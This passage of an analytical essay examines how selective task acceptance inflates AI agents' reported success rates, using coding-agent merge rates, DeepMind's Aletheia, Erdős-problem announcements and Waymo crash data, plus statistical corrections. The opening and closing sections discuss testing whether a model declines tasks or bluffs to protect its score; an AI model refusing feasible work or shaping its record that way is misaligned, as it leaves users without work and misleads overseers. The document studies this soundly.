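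The experiment would need another group whose score is visible but has no effect on later offers, in case mentioning a score is enough to make a model cautious. It would also need several prompt wordings, given how much the bluffing rate varied in the Confidence Game, and enough rounds for agents to see their offers shrink after a bad result.

A second version could use real tasks and leave the model to judge its own chances. Researchers would run the model many times on each task beforehand to measure its success rate, and afterwards would have it attempt every task it declined, without counting the result. They could then see whether it was declining tasks it would usually have completed.

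Changing the prompt would not reveal an incentive that a model had learned in training. To test for that, researchers could train two copies of a small model, rewarding one for its success rate on the tasks it accepts and the other for its success rate on all the tasks it is offered. They would then compare how often each copy refuses tasks when the prompt doesn't mention a score.

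## The published records of deployed agents

An experiment can hold the tasks fixed and vary only how an agent's score is calculated. The records of deployed agents lack such controls, so readers have to work out who excluded tasks from the count, when, and why. Coding agents leave a public record on GitHub, and Google DeepMind has published detailed results for Aletheia, its mathematics agent. Waymo's driverless cars are a different kind of AI system, but the company publishes unusually detailed data on their crashes and mileage.

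### Pull requests that users approve first

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. The project's maintainers can merge the change into the main version, close the request without merging it, or leave it open indefinitely. Whoever opens the request can mark it as a draft to show that the work isn't finished.

LogicStar's dashboard *Agents in the Wild* has counted pull requests on GitHub since May 2025 and sorts them by the agent that wrote them. Its merge rate is merged requests divided by closed ones. The table uses a snapshot from May 2026. The last column gives merged requests as a share of all requests opened, the measure some other trackers use.

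| Author | Requests opened | Merged ÷ closed | Merged ÷ opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,079,554 | 93.4% | 86.6% |
| Google Jules | 237,311 | 93.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Code | 17,009 | 87.3% | 78.0% |
| Cursor | 204,823 | 83.7% | 55.0% |
| Humans | 20,900,208 | 80.3% | 71.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 320,077 | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 24,337 | 74.1% | 62.0% |

LogicStar leaves out open requests because they are either still under review or forgotten, and neither counts as a success or a failure. That is reasonable, but a third of Cursor's requests were still open, so it ranks ahead of human programmers when open requests are left out and last in the table when they are included.

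The gap between Codex and Copilot may also reflect when each agent opens a pull request. LogicStar warns that Codex opens one only after a person has approved the code, while Copilot opens a draft immediately. Bad code that a user looks at and throws away therefore counts as a failure for Copilot but is left out of Codex's record.

The dashboard can't count proposals that never became pull requests. If Codex's users discarded 17% of its proposals, the share that ended in a merge would be 0.83 × 93.4% = 77.5%, almost exactly Copilot's rate. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the actual discard rate is 2% or 40%.

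The user makes this selection after the agent has done the work. She probably rejects code simply because she doesn't want it, since she gains nothing from a high merge rate for Codex. OpenAI does benefit from a high rate, and it designed the approval step. But asking a person to check code before it goes public is an ordinary precaution, and the merge rate is no evidence that OpenAI had another motive.

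Codex also tends to work on less demanding projects. GitHub users can give a project a star to bookmark it, and most of Codex's requests go to projects with ten stars or fewer. Agents' merge rates fall considerably on more popular projects, while those of human programmers are steadier. On a very small project, the person who asked Codex for a change may also decide whether to merge it. In that case, the 93.4% partly measures how often people accept work they have already approved.

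### Comparing agents on the same type of task

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) started from the same 33,596 pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues studied, all from projects with at least 100 stars. It kept the 7,156 that were closed, came from projects with permissive licences, and had at least one review or comment from someone other than the creator.

In this smaller set, maintainers merged 77.9% of Codex's requests, 15 percentage points less than on the dashboard. All the other agents that appear in both sources also had lower merge rates. The filter may be one reason, because it removes code that a user merged without discussion. But it also removes requests that everyone ignored, which should raise the rate. The sources also cover different periods, since Pinna and colleagues' data end in the summer of 2025.

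Acceptance depended heavily on the type of work. Maintainers merged 84.0% of "chores" (routine maintenance) and 82.1% of documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of changes meant to improve performance.

Devin had 61.6% of its requests accepted overall, far behind Codex, but on software tests it led Codex by 64.7% to 59.6%. That lead may be due to chance. Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents on particular types of task, and only six of the 64 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Five of the six concerned bug fixes and one concerned new features, so Devin's lead on tests was not among them.

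In Pinna and colleagues' data, maintainers accepted 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. That 37-point gap between agents is larger than the 29-point gap between chores and performance work. These figures don't fit the paper's claim that task type is a dominant factor, with an effect that substantially exceeds the differences between agents on the same type of task.

The published shares of each type of task also allow a rough estimate of how much of Codex's lead over Devin the mix could explain. Suppose both agents had the average acceptance rate for each type of task, so that only their mix differed. Features, fixes, documentation and restructuring of existing code make up 76% of Codex's requests and 87% of Devin's. Even if the rest of Codex's work was all chores and the rest of Devin's was all performance work, Codex would lead by about 6 points, compared with its actual lead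 of 16.

So the choice of broad task type explains at most about a third of the gap. Ability could explain the rest, but so could differences in difficulty within each type, since a "fix" may mean correcting a typo or tracking down a fault that appears once a week. The approval step may also contribute to the gap. Copilot's requests received an average of 4.94 reviews each and Codex's 1.39, as we would expect if Codex's users did some of the reviewing in private. Pinna and colleagues caution that this difference could also come from harder tasks or stricter projects.

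A record can also improve while the tasks get harder. Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, even though the share of new features in its work grew by 9.8 points between the early and late parts of the period. Features have a below-average acceptance rate, so the change in mix probably made Devin's improvement look slightly smaller than it was. Even if all the added features had replaced chores, the change would have lowered its acceptance rate by less than 2 points.

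None of these figures includes a task that an agent declined. If a coding agent refused a user's request for a change, there would be no pull request to count.

### Aletheia's blank answers

Aletheia's record includes refusals. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three parts, all built on Google's Gemini models. A generator proposes a proof, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a proof. If the agent reaches a fixed number of attempts first, it reports that it has no solution.

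The system uses a separate verifier because the models often recognized flaws in a finished proof that they had missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aletheia answered 29 and scored 96% on those. On a harder set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, left the rest blank, and got more than 82% of its answers right. An agent that answered exactly 60% and got 82% of those right would have solved about 49% of the whole set.

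In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released a more public test called FirstProof. It consisted of ten questions from their own research whose proofs they had not yet published, and anyone could try them for about a week. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Aletheia solved six of the ten and gave no answer on the other four.

That result combines two runs of Aletheia, each on a different Gemini model, called A and B here. Both versions answered the same six problems, and the team used its own mathematical expertise to choose the better answer to each.

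| Version | Problems answered | Correct | Success rate on answers | Success rate on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A | 6 | 4 | 67% | 40% |
| Aletheia B | 6 | 5 | 83% | 50% |
| Better answer of the two | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% |

A mathematician who used only one version would have received one or two bad proofs, with no indication of which ones were bad. Version A made a critical error on one problem and gave an inadequate proof for another. Version B misread a question by giving a technical term an outdated meaning.

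One of the six successes is also open to dispute. Seven experts reviewed version B's answer to the eighth problem, and five accepted it. None found an error, but they disagreed about whether a proof with such sketchy steps was "publishable after minor revisions", which was the team's own standard. If that answer counts as a failure, B has four correct answers and the pair has five.

Feng and colleagues disclosed all of this, including the separate results for each version. They also wrote that letting experts pick the best of many attempts would give a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with an AI's ability. Choosing between two attempts is a mild case of this. They added that their work does not represent everything Google tried on FirstProof, so six out of ten is one team's result rather than the company's.

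Aletheia left four problems blank. Sometimes it stated that it had found no solution, and sometimes it ran out of time. In one case, version B produced a proof, but a final automatic check marked it wrong and removed it. Coverage also depended on how much computing the team was willing to pay for. The seventh problem took roughly ten times as much computing as any earlier problem, and with a smaller budget it might also have been left blank.

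Aletheia's designers say they let it give up because they consider reliability the main obstacle to using AI in mathematical research. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for fewer wrong ones. The evaluation supports them, since every problem took the time of at least two academic mathematicians and the disputed one took seven. Checking a wrong proof takes so much expert time that, by the earlier rule for prudent refusal, an agent should submit a proof only if it is fairly likely to be right.

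The same policy also raises the success rate on answered problems, so a designer who cared only about appearances might have chosen it too. But the team published the four blanks next to the six solutions, so readers can see that coverage was 60%. A team that wanted to mislead would have had little reason to do that.

### Announced proofs and unreported failures

Most public claims about AI and mathematics don't include a figure for coverage. In a 2026 post, the mathematician Terence Tao called this one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. A person or company that tries an AI on an open problem and makes no progress has little reason to report it. Reported failures are also less likely than successes to spread on social media. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported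 failures."

Whoever ran the model decides what to announce after seeing the result, and readers then decide which announcements to pass on. A lack of interest in failures is enough for Tao's explanation to hold, even if nobody is deceptive.

Many of the announcements concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the problems, and Tao started a wiki that tracks AI contributions to solving them. The wiki carries several warnings, which The Decoder summarizes. Some of the problems are far harder than others, and nobody has seriously studied many of the easy ones, so a problem may have stayed open for 50 years only because nobody tried it.

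Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database of AI attempts that includes the failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that the database showed success rates of only one to two percent in early 2026, mostly on easier problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is useful mainly for showing how many attempts failed for each announced success at the time.

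DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open over one week in December 2025. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened at each stage.

| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Answered, with the verifier's approval | 212 | 30.3% |
| Clear enough for humans to grade | 200 | 28.6% |
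| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct as Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

Someone could quote a success rate of 31.5% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200) or 1.9% (13 of 700) from this one run. The first two differ because 50 answers were valid proofs of the wrong statement. Aletheia had often read a technical term in a permissible but unintended way, and sometimes the problem's wording, either in the list or by Erdős himself, was flawed, which could make the problem trivial.

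*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, argues that the 1.9% is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include eight problems whose solutions were already in the literature, and for five of those eight, Aletheia's contribution was to find the existing solution. The 700 were the problems labeled "open" on one website, and some of them were not open.

The number of new solutions kept falling as people checked. It fell from a high of nine to five because they found earlier work that the team had missed, not because of mathematical errors. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* counts four, so an announcement in the first week would have claimed about twice as many. The team doubts that any one of them would merit a research paper, and thinks it very plausible that humans had already found the remaining ones without publishing them.

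Aletheia's verifier selected the first 212 answers, again to save human experts time. Its selection was much less accurate than in February, with 68.5% of the gradable answers fundamentally flawed. The February models were newer, and Feng and colleagues describe the FirstProof results as a promising gain in accuracy. But the two sets of problems are hard to compare, because the FirstProof mathematicians already had a proof of every statement they posed, whereas an open problem may have no proof that anyone can find.

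The human graders looked only at the answers the verifier approved. Nobody knows how many of the 488 discarded attempts contained a correct proof, so the run can't show how well Aletheia distinguishes its good proofs from its bad ones.

DeepMind displayed these figures prominently on Tao's advice. Feng and colleagues criticize arguments that AI accelerates mathematics when they present only the cases where it did. Such accounts leave out the time people spent checking wrong proofs and searching for earlier solutions. A company could publish only the five solutions instead of a full count like this one, and readers would have no way of knowing about the rest.

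Independent tests, such as the fixed problem set of Adamczewski and Bloom, take that choice away. FirstProof also moved toward independent testing. Its organizers enforced no rules and graded nothing in the first round, but for the second they tested and graded the systems themselves between March and June 2026 (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

Developers could still decide whether to enter. The organizers tested four systems, and Nature reports that OpenAI was the only big company to take part. The other three came from academic groups in Los Angeles, Princeton and Zurich, which had built their own checking procedures around existing chatbots. The Zurich system did best, with six of ten problems. Google's Aletheia was not among the four. A company might stay away because it fears a poor result, doesn't want to hand over an unreleased model, or has nobody with the time, and readers can't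 tell which from a results table.

### Where Waymo's cars drive

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% lower.

The obvious objection is that a taxi company can choose easy roads. Waymo addresses this by adjusting the human figure to the places where its cars drive. It starts from police crash reports and estimates of total traffic in the same counties, and counts only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, without freeways. It then divides the map into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

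human benchmark = Σₐ (share of Waymo's miles in area a) × (human crash rate in area a).

In a hypothetical county, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their overall rate is 3. A robotaxi company does three-quarters of its driving downtown, and human drivers with that mix would have a rate of 5. If its cars have 1 crash per million miles, their crash rate is 67% lower than the county's overall human rate but 80% lower than the rate for human drivers with the same mix. Adjusting for where the cars drive can help or hurt a company's record, and here it helps because the company's passengers want to travel downtown.

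This corrects for the mix of difficulty, which merge rates don't, but the correction is incomplete. The traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Neither Waymo's cars nor the human drivers face appreciable snow in the five metropolitan areas compared.

Another adjustment adds to the human rate the injury crashes that people never report to the police, an estimated 32% of the total, because Waymo has to report all of its own. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's rate is lower either way, but the size of the advantage depends partly on an estimate that may not fit every city.

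An outside study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers but the sample was small.

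According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that study is limited because robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag opened, which happens whether or not anyone is inside, also fell by 82%.

The other limit is that the comparison excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Suppose Waymo's cars drove the same mix of roads as human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes on ordinary streets and the same crash rate on freeways. They would then have 53% fewer crashes overall (0.78 × 68%). If they crashed twice as often as human drivers on freeways, the overall reduction would be only 31%. Nothing suggests that they do, but the published comparison can't rule it out.

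Waymo says it left out freeways because it had too few miles there for a statistical comparison, and it plans to report them separately. The timing fits that explanation, since Waymo did not begin offering freeway trips to passengers in California until November 2025. Passengers choose their trips, but only in the cities and on the roads that Waymo decides to offer.

### The withdrawal from freeways

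On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". As Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

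The order applied only to California, but Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. It had already paused them once that year, in May. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Trips on ordinary streets continued.

According to the company, none of the November incidents led to a collision or an injury, so they would not have affected its crash statistics even if those had covered freeways. A regulator who looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act, so the outcomes counted in a record can matter as much as the tasks it includes.

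In this case a company with a valuable reputation did turn down work, although in California the DMV made the decision. A wish to protect its reputation could explain Waymo's decision to stop the trips elsewhere, but so could concern for safety or the hope of getting its California permit back sooner. Waymo is very unlikely to have stopped them to improve its published comparison with human drivers, because that comparison never included freeway driving.

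The withdrawal also shows how slowly a long record reflects change. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, on the difficulty of judging software that keeps changing. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes and the cars then drove another 10 million miles, which takes Waymo a matter of weeks, the cumulative reduction would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%. Waymo points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the record by software version would leave too few crashes per version for firm conclusions. Both points are fair, but passengers want to know how safe the current version is.

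She is also relying on remote workers she can't see. A car can request information from them when it encounters something unusual, and Waymo counts those miles as driverless. Like Fin's resolution rate, the record measures the whole service, not the software's ability alone.

### Who made each selection

| Record | Who left tasks out, and when | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's merge rate | Users, after seeing the code but before opening a pull request | Probably to discard poor code, but nobody recorded it |
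| Pinna and colleagues' acceptance rates | Users, when they assigned work, and the researchers, when they filtered the data | Unknown for users; the researchers wanted requests that someone had evaluated |
| Aletheia on FirstProof | Aletheia's verifier, before a human saw the answer, and the team, when it chose between two answers | The designers say the verifier saves experts' time |
| Announced Erdős solutions | Whoever ran the model, after seeing the result | Tao's explanation is that failures bring little reward |
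| FirstProof's second round | Companies, by not entering | Unknown |
| Waymo's crash comparison | Waymo, when it chose where to operate and which roads to compare | It says it had too few freeway miles |

If a model declined more of the same tasks when refusals didn't count against it, that would be a sign that it was guarding its reputation. None of these records includes that comparison. Most don't list an agent's refusals, so they can't be used to rule out the behaviour either.

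Aletheia comes closest, because a model did decide which proofs to withhold. But the prompt for the final check told the model to act as a referee for a leading journal, search for errors and reject any proof that it couldn't repair. A model that followed those instructions would withhold the same proofs whether or not a score played any part in its decisions.

The companies have clearer incentives than the models do, but not all of these incentives favour caution. Intercom, for example, charges a fee for each resolved conversation. Users, designers and publishers produced the selection visible in these records. That selection is enough to make a success rate misleading, but it is not by itself evidence that a model was protecting its own reputation.

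## How far selection distorts a reliability estimate, and what corrects it

Whether a 95% success rate misleads a customer depends on how she plans to use the agent. If her own staff will do the tasks it declines, she needs its success rate on the tasks it accepts. The published 95% is a fair guide to that, provided that her tasks resemble earlier ones and the agent keeps choosing tasks the same way. If she has nobody else to do the declined tasks, she needs its success rate on every task she offers. The 95% doesn't measure that, because it excludes the 40 tasks in 100 that the hypothetical agent declined.

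A change in selection can also make an old record misleading. Suppose the operator drops a rule that kept certain topics from the agent. The agent now accepts 80 tasks in 100 instead of 60, and completes half of the extra 20. Its success rate falls from 95% to 84% (67 of 80), even though it is no worse at any task.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

Let c be the coverage, r the observed success rate, and d the success rate the agent would have had on the tasks it declined. Its rate on all offered tasks is then

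R = cr + (1 − c)d.

Nobody has observed d, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

cr ≤ R ≤ cr + (1 − c).

With 95% success at 60% coverage, R lies between 57% and 97%. The economist Charles Manski popularized bounds of this kind around 1990. The gap between the bounds is 1 − c, here 40 percentage points, and more results don't narrow it. If the agent completes 57 of 60 accepted tasks, its long-run success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 86% to 98% because of chance alone. With 5,700 out of 6,000, that range shrinks to 94.4–95.6%, but the rate on all offered tasks could still be anywhere from about 57% to 97%.

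Subtracting R from r gives the amount by which the success rate overstates the agent's reliability:

r − R = (1 − c)(r − d).

The error is the share of tasks declined times the gap between accepted and declined tasks. For an observed rate of 95%, the overstatement in percentage points is:

| Success rate on declined tasks | 90% coverage | 60% coverage | 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
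| 70% | 2.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 26 | 45.5 |
| 0% | 9.5 | 38 | 66.5 |

At 90% coverage, even the worst case is tolerable for many purposes. The success rate can also understate reliability if the declined tasks were easier than the accepted ones, which can happen when the operator rules out tasks for legal reasons. At 60% coverage and 95% success, it understates reliability by at most 2 percentage points.

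Modest assumptions narrow the bounds. If the agent would have done no better on the declined tasks than on the accepted ones, the upper bound falls from 97% to 95%. If it would have completed at least 30% of the declined tasks, the lower bound rises from 57% to 69%. But if the vendor doesn't publish coverage, R could be almost anything. A rival that advertises 85% but accepts 95% of offers has an R between 81% and 86%, so a customer with nobody else to take the refused tasks knows much more about the rival than about this agent.

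### When the weaker agent has the better record

Selection can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and accepts equal numbers of each. Agent B succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and nine out of ten tasks it accepts are easy. B's overall success rate is 86% and A's is 77.5%, even though A is more reliable on both kinds of task.

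| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Observed success rate | Rate if half the tasks were easy | Rate if 90% were easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| Agent B | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% | 86% |

B is worse at both kinds of task, but its record is 8.5 points better. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. B's easier mix adds 16 points to its rate, which more than offsets the 7.5 points by which it trails A on an even mix.

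The obvious correction is to compare the agents within each type of task, or to recalculate both records for the same mix of tasks. A leads on any mix, though by 7.5 points on one of the two mixes and 5.5 on the other. If each agent were better at a different type of task, the ranking would also depend on the mix, and a customer should use the mix of her own tasks. Risk adjustment in surgeons' report cards applies the same principle with finer categories.

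The comparison assumes that, within each type, the tasks an agent accepted were as difficult as those it declined. It also needs enough results of each type. An agent that has never accepted a hard task has no success rate on hard tasks to compare.

### Weighting, and where it fails

Some records have too many relevant features, such as a task's length, language and customer, for a simple table. An evaluator with a log of every offer can instead estimate how likely the agent was to accept each task and weight each accepted task by one divided by that probability.

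Suppose the invented agent's 100 offers were 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. It accepted 45 of the easy tasks and completed 44, and it accepted 15 of the hard ones and completed 13. It accepted 90% of the easy tasks, so each of those counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 tasks. It accepted only 30% of the hard ones, so each counts as 1/0.3 = 3.33. The estimated number of successes on all 100 offers is

44 × 1.11 + 13 × 3.33 = 92.2.

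With only two types of task, comparing results within each type gives the same answer as weighting. Weighting is unreliable when the agent rarely accepts a type of task. If it accepts 1% of them, each result counts as 100 tasks, so a single failure can change the whole estimate.

The estimate of 92% may still be far too high. Suppose the agent looked at the files for every task and accepted only those that seemed promising. Of the tasks it declined, it would have completed three of the five easy ones and 10 of the 35 hard ones. Its true rate on all 100 offers would then be

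44 + 3 + 13 + 10 = 70%.

The raw success rate overstates this by 25 points, and the adjusted rate still overstates it by 22. The adjustment treats the 15 accepted hard tasks as typical of all 50, but the agent chose them because they were atypical. An evaluator can't detect this from the published results, which would look the same if the agent had chosen at random. Dividing the tasks into more categories helps only if the categories capture what the agent noticed in the files.

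How much this matters depends on who selects the tasks. If a product rule sends every refund request to a human, the evaluator can see the reason for each refusal but has no results on refunds to compare. If the model judges each task itself, the adjustment can miss most of the error. In the experiments on foresight, models' estimates before starting hard programming tasks were only slightly better than chance. That would limit the error, but it would be larger for a model with better foresight.

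### Learning from days when the agent is less choosy

James Heckman published a correction for selection based on private signals in the 1970s. Economists first used it for problems such as estimating what women without paid jobs would have earned, when wages were recorded only for women who had one.

In his model, the agent accepts a task if z + u is above zero, where z summarizes what the evaluator can see and u is the agent's private signal. The result y depends on visible features x and on a hidden factor that may be correlated with u. If both follow bell curves, the average result on accepted tasks is

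E[y | accepted] = xβ + ρσ · φ(z)/Φ(z).

Here β measures the effect of the visible features, ρ is the correlation between the private signal and the hidden factor, and σ is the spread of the hidden factor. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the area under the curve to the left of z. It is large when the agent accepts few tasks like this one and close to zero when it accepts nearly all of them. The evaluator estimates the ratio from the log of offers and includes it as a variable in the analysis of results. If the ratio's coefficient is positive, the agent's private signal helped it avoid failures. Statisticians use a closely related model when each result is either a success or a failure.

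The method works well only if something affects whether the agent accepts a task but not whether it would succeed. A limit on workload might do this. Suppose that on quiet days an agent accepts 90 of every 100 offers and completes 72. On busy days the limit makes it accept only its 50 most promising offers, and it completes 46. If customers offer the same kinds of task on quiet and busy days, the 40 extra tasks on quiet days bring 26 extra successes. The agent therefore succeeds at 65% of the tasks it would drop on a busy day, compared with 92% of those it would keep.

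The agent still declines ten tasks in 100 on quiet days, so its success rate on all offers must be between 72% and 82%. A bell-curve model fitted to these figures estimates a success rate of 28% on those ten tasks and 75% overall. An evaluator who simply pooled equal numbers of quiet and busy days would get 84%.

The 72–82% range depends only on the days being comparable, but the 75% estimate also depends on the assumed curves. Both would be wrong if the agent's tools ran more slowly on busy days, because the workload would then directly affect the agent's chance of success. Without a variable like the workload limit, the correction depends almost entirely on the shape of the curves, which the evaluator can't check for the declined tasks.

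### Judging difficulty by other agents' results

An evaluator can also estimate a task's difficulty from how other agents did on it. Suppose one agent completed 85% of tasks on which other agents averaged 80%, and another completed 55% of tasks on which others averaged 40%. The first agent beat the average by 5 points and the second by 15, so the second ranks higher after adjusting for difficulty, despite its lower success rate.

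A common version estimates both sides at once:

score of agent i on task j = ability of i − difficulty of j + error.

Agents that have attempted some of the same tasks link the whole set. ForecastBench, which scores the predictions of AI systems and people, uses a model of this form to compare participants who answered different questions.

The method assumes that the other agents didn't choose their tasks by private signals either. Suppose five of ten agents can do a task, and only those five accept it. All of them succeed, so the task looks trivial. If a sixth agent then attempts it and fails, its score falls sharply, although half of the ten would have failed. The formula also assumes that, apart from differences in general ability, a task is equally hard for every agent, which is doubtful when agents specialize.

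### Random checks on declined tasks

The most reliable correction is to have the agent attempt a random sample of declined tasks, drawn by someone other than the agent or its vendor. The agent can work on a copy, so a failure doesn't harm the customer.

Suppose an evaluator picks 20 of the 40 tasks that the invented agent declined, and it completes seven. The agent is now known to have completed 57 + 7 = 64 of the 100 tasks, and only 20 remain unknown. Without any further assumptions, the bounds narrow from 57–97% to 64–84%. If the 20 are typical of all 40, the estimate is

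0.57 + 0.4 × 7/20 = 71%,

with a margin of error of about 6 points. The true figure in the example was 70%, which no adjustment based on visible difficulty came near.

Checking only the declined tasks is efficient because only 40% of any error in d carries over to the overall rate. On a larger record with the same coverage, checking 100 randomly chosen declined tasks would estimate d to within about 9 points and the overall rate to within about 4.

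The agent has to try as hard on the checks as on its usual work. If a model recognizes a check, or the operator gives it less computing time, the reliability estimate will be too low. The agent must also still be allowed to refuse some tasks, such as dangerous requests. The random choice has to cover every task offered. Randomization could not remove the bias in METR's experiment because the developers had already held back some tasks.

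### Fixed problem sets

A benchmark can stop models from choosing their tasks by giving every model the same ones and counting every blank as a failure, which makes coverage 100%. FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 unsolved problems from Adamczewski and Bloom, works this way. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced it on 1 September. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

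In the first results, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. A lead of two problems could easily be luck, but when Adamczewski and Bloom ran repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four.

The fixed budget also kept a third success out of the score. GPT-6 Astra disproved another conjecture, which Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch had tracked spending using those of a cheaper model. At the actual prices the solution cost $405, which was over budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. With more attempts and larger budgets, the model solved five of the 68, or 7%, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official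 run.

By 29 October 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 (25%) as solved, many of them in a large release from OpenAI that month. This figure counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI and on any budget, so it is not a score for any model.

Once people publish solutions, later models may learn them in training. The benchmark's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. But dropping problems is also a form of task selection. Dropping the 17 solved problems would lower GPT-6 Astra's original score from 3% to zero, so scores on the shorter list would not be comparable with those first published.

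Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, which tends to lower scores. The score may also understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. First Proof (2026) reports a much better result for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of ten research problems in October. The problems' authors already had solutions of at most 12 pages, and expert reviewers graded written proofs. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, solved nine but cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

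### The denominator behind an announcement

Only whoever ran the model can report the success rate behind announced results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the ten came from 20 problems or 2,000.

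The company was more open in October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on attempted problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems. The papers covered 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke the results down further, which gives several possible success rates:

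| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof at release | About 156 | 3.9% |

The last figure partly reflects how many proofs OpenAI had translated into Lean by then. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. A different set of problems could explain the lower rate in October, so it doesn't show that the model had become worse.

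Even this count combines results that took different amounts of computing. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but a major result about the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing. To estimate what three hours would achieve on a new problem, a mathematician would need to know the success rate without such exceptions and how OpenAI chose the 4,000.

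### Separate reputation cards

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record, or "reputation card", for each type of work an agent does. Each card shows the agent's success rate, how recent the results are, and how thoroughly someone checked them. When a customer offers a task, the marketplace uses only the matching card and gives more weight to recent and well-checked results.

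In their example, a customer needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 92% of 500 debugging tasks, but has only 10 security tasks on record, which automated scanners checked. The other has completed 85% of 30 security audits, which human experts checked. The customer would favour the first agent based on a single overall score, but the second based on the cards.

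This prevents the kind of reversal in which agent B beat agent A, as long as the cards separate easy work from hard. It doesn't correct for selection within a card, because the cards don't record declined tasks. If the second agent had accepted only half of the audits customers offered it, its success rate on all of them could be anywhere from 42.5% to 92.5%. Dividing a record into cards also leaves fewer results on each. With 30 audits, luck alone leaves the success rate uncertain, within a range of roughly 68% to 94%.

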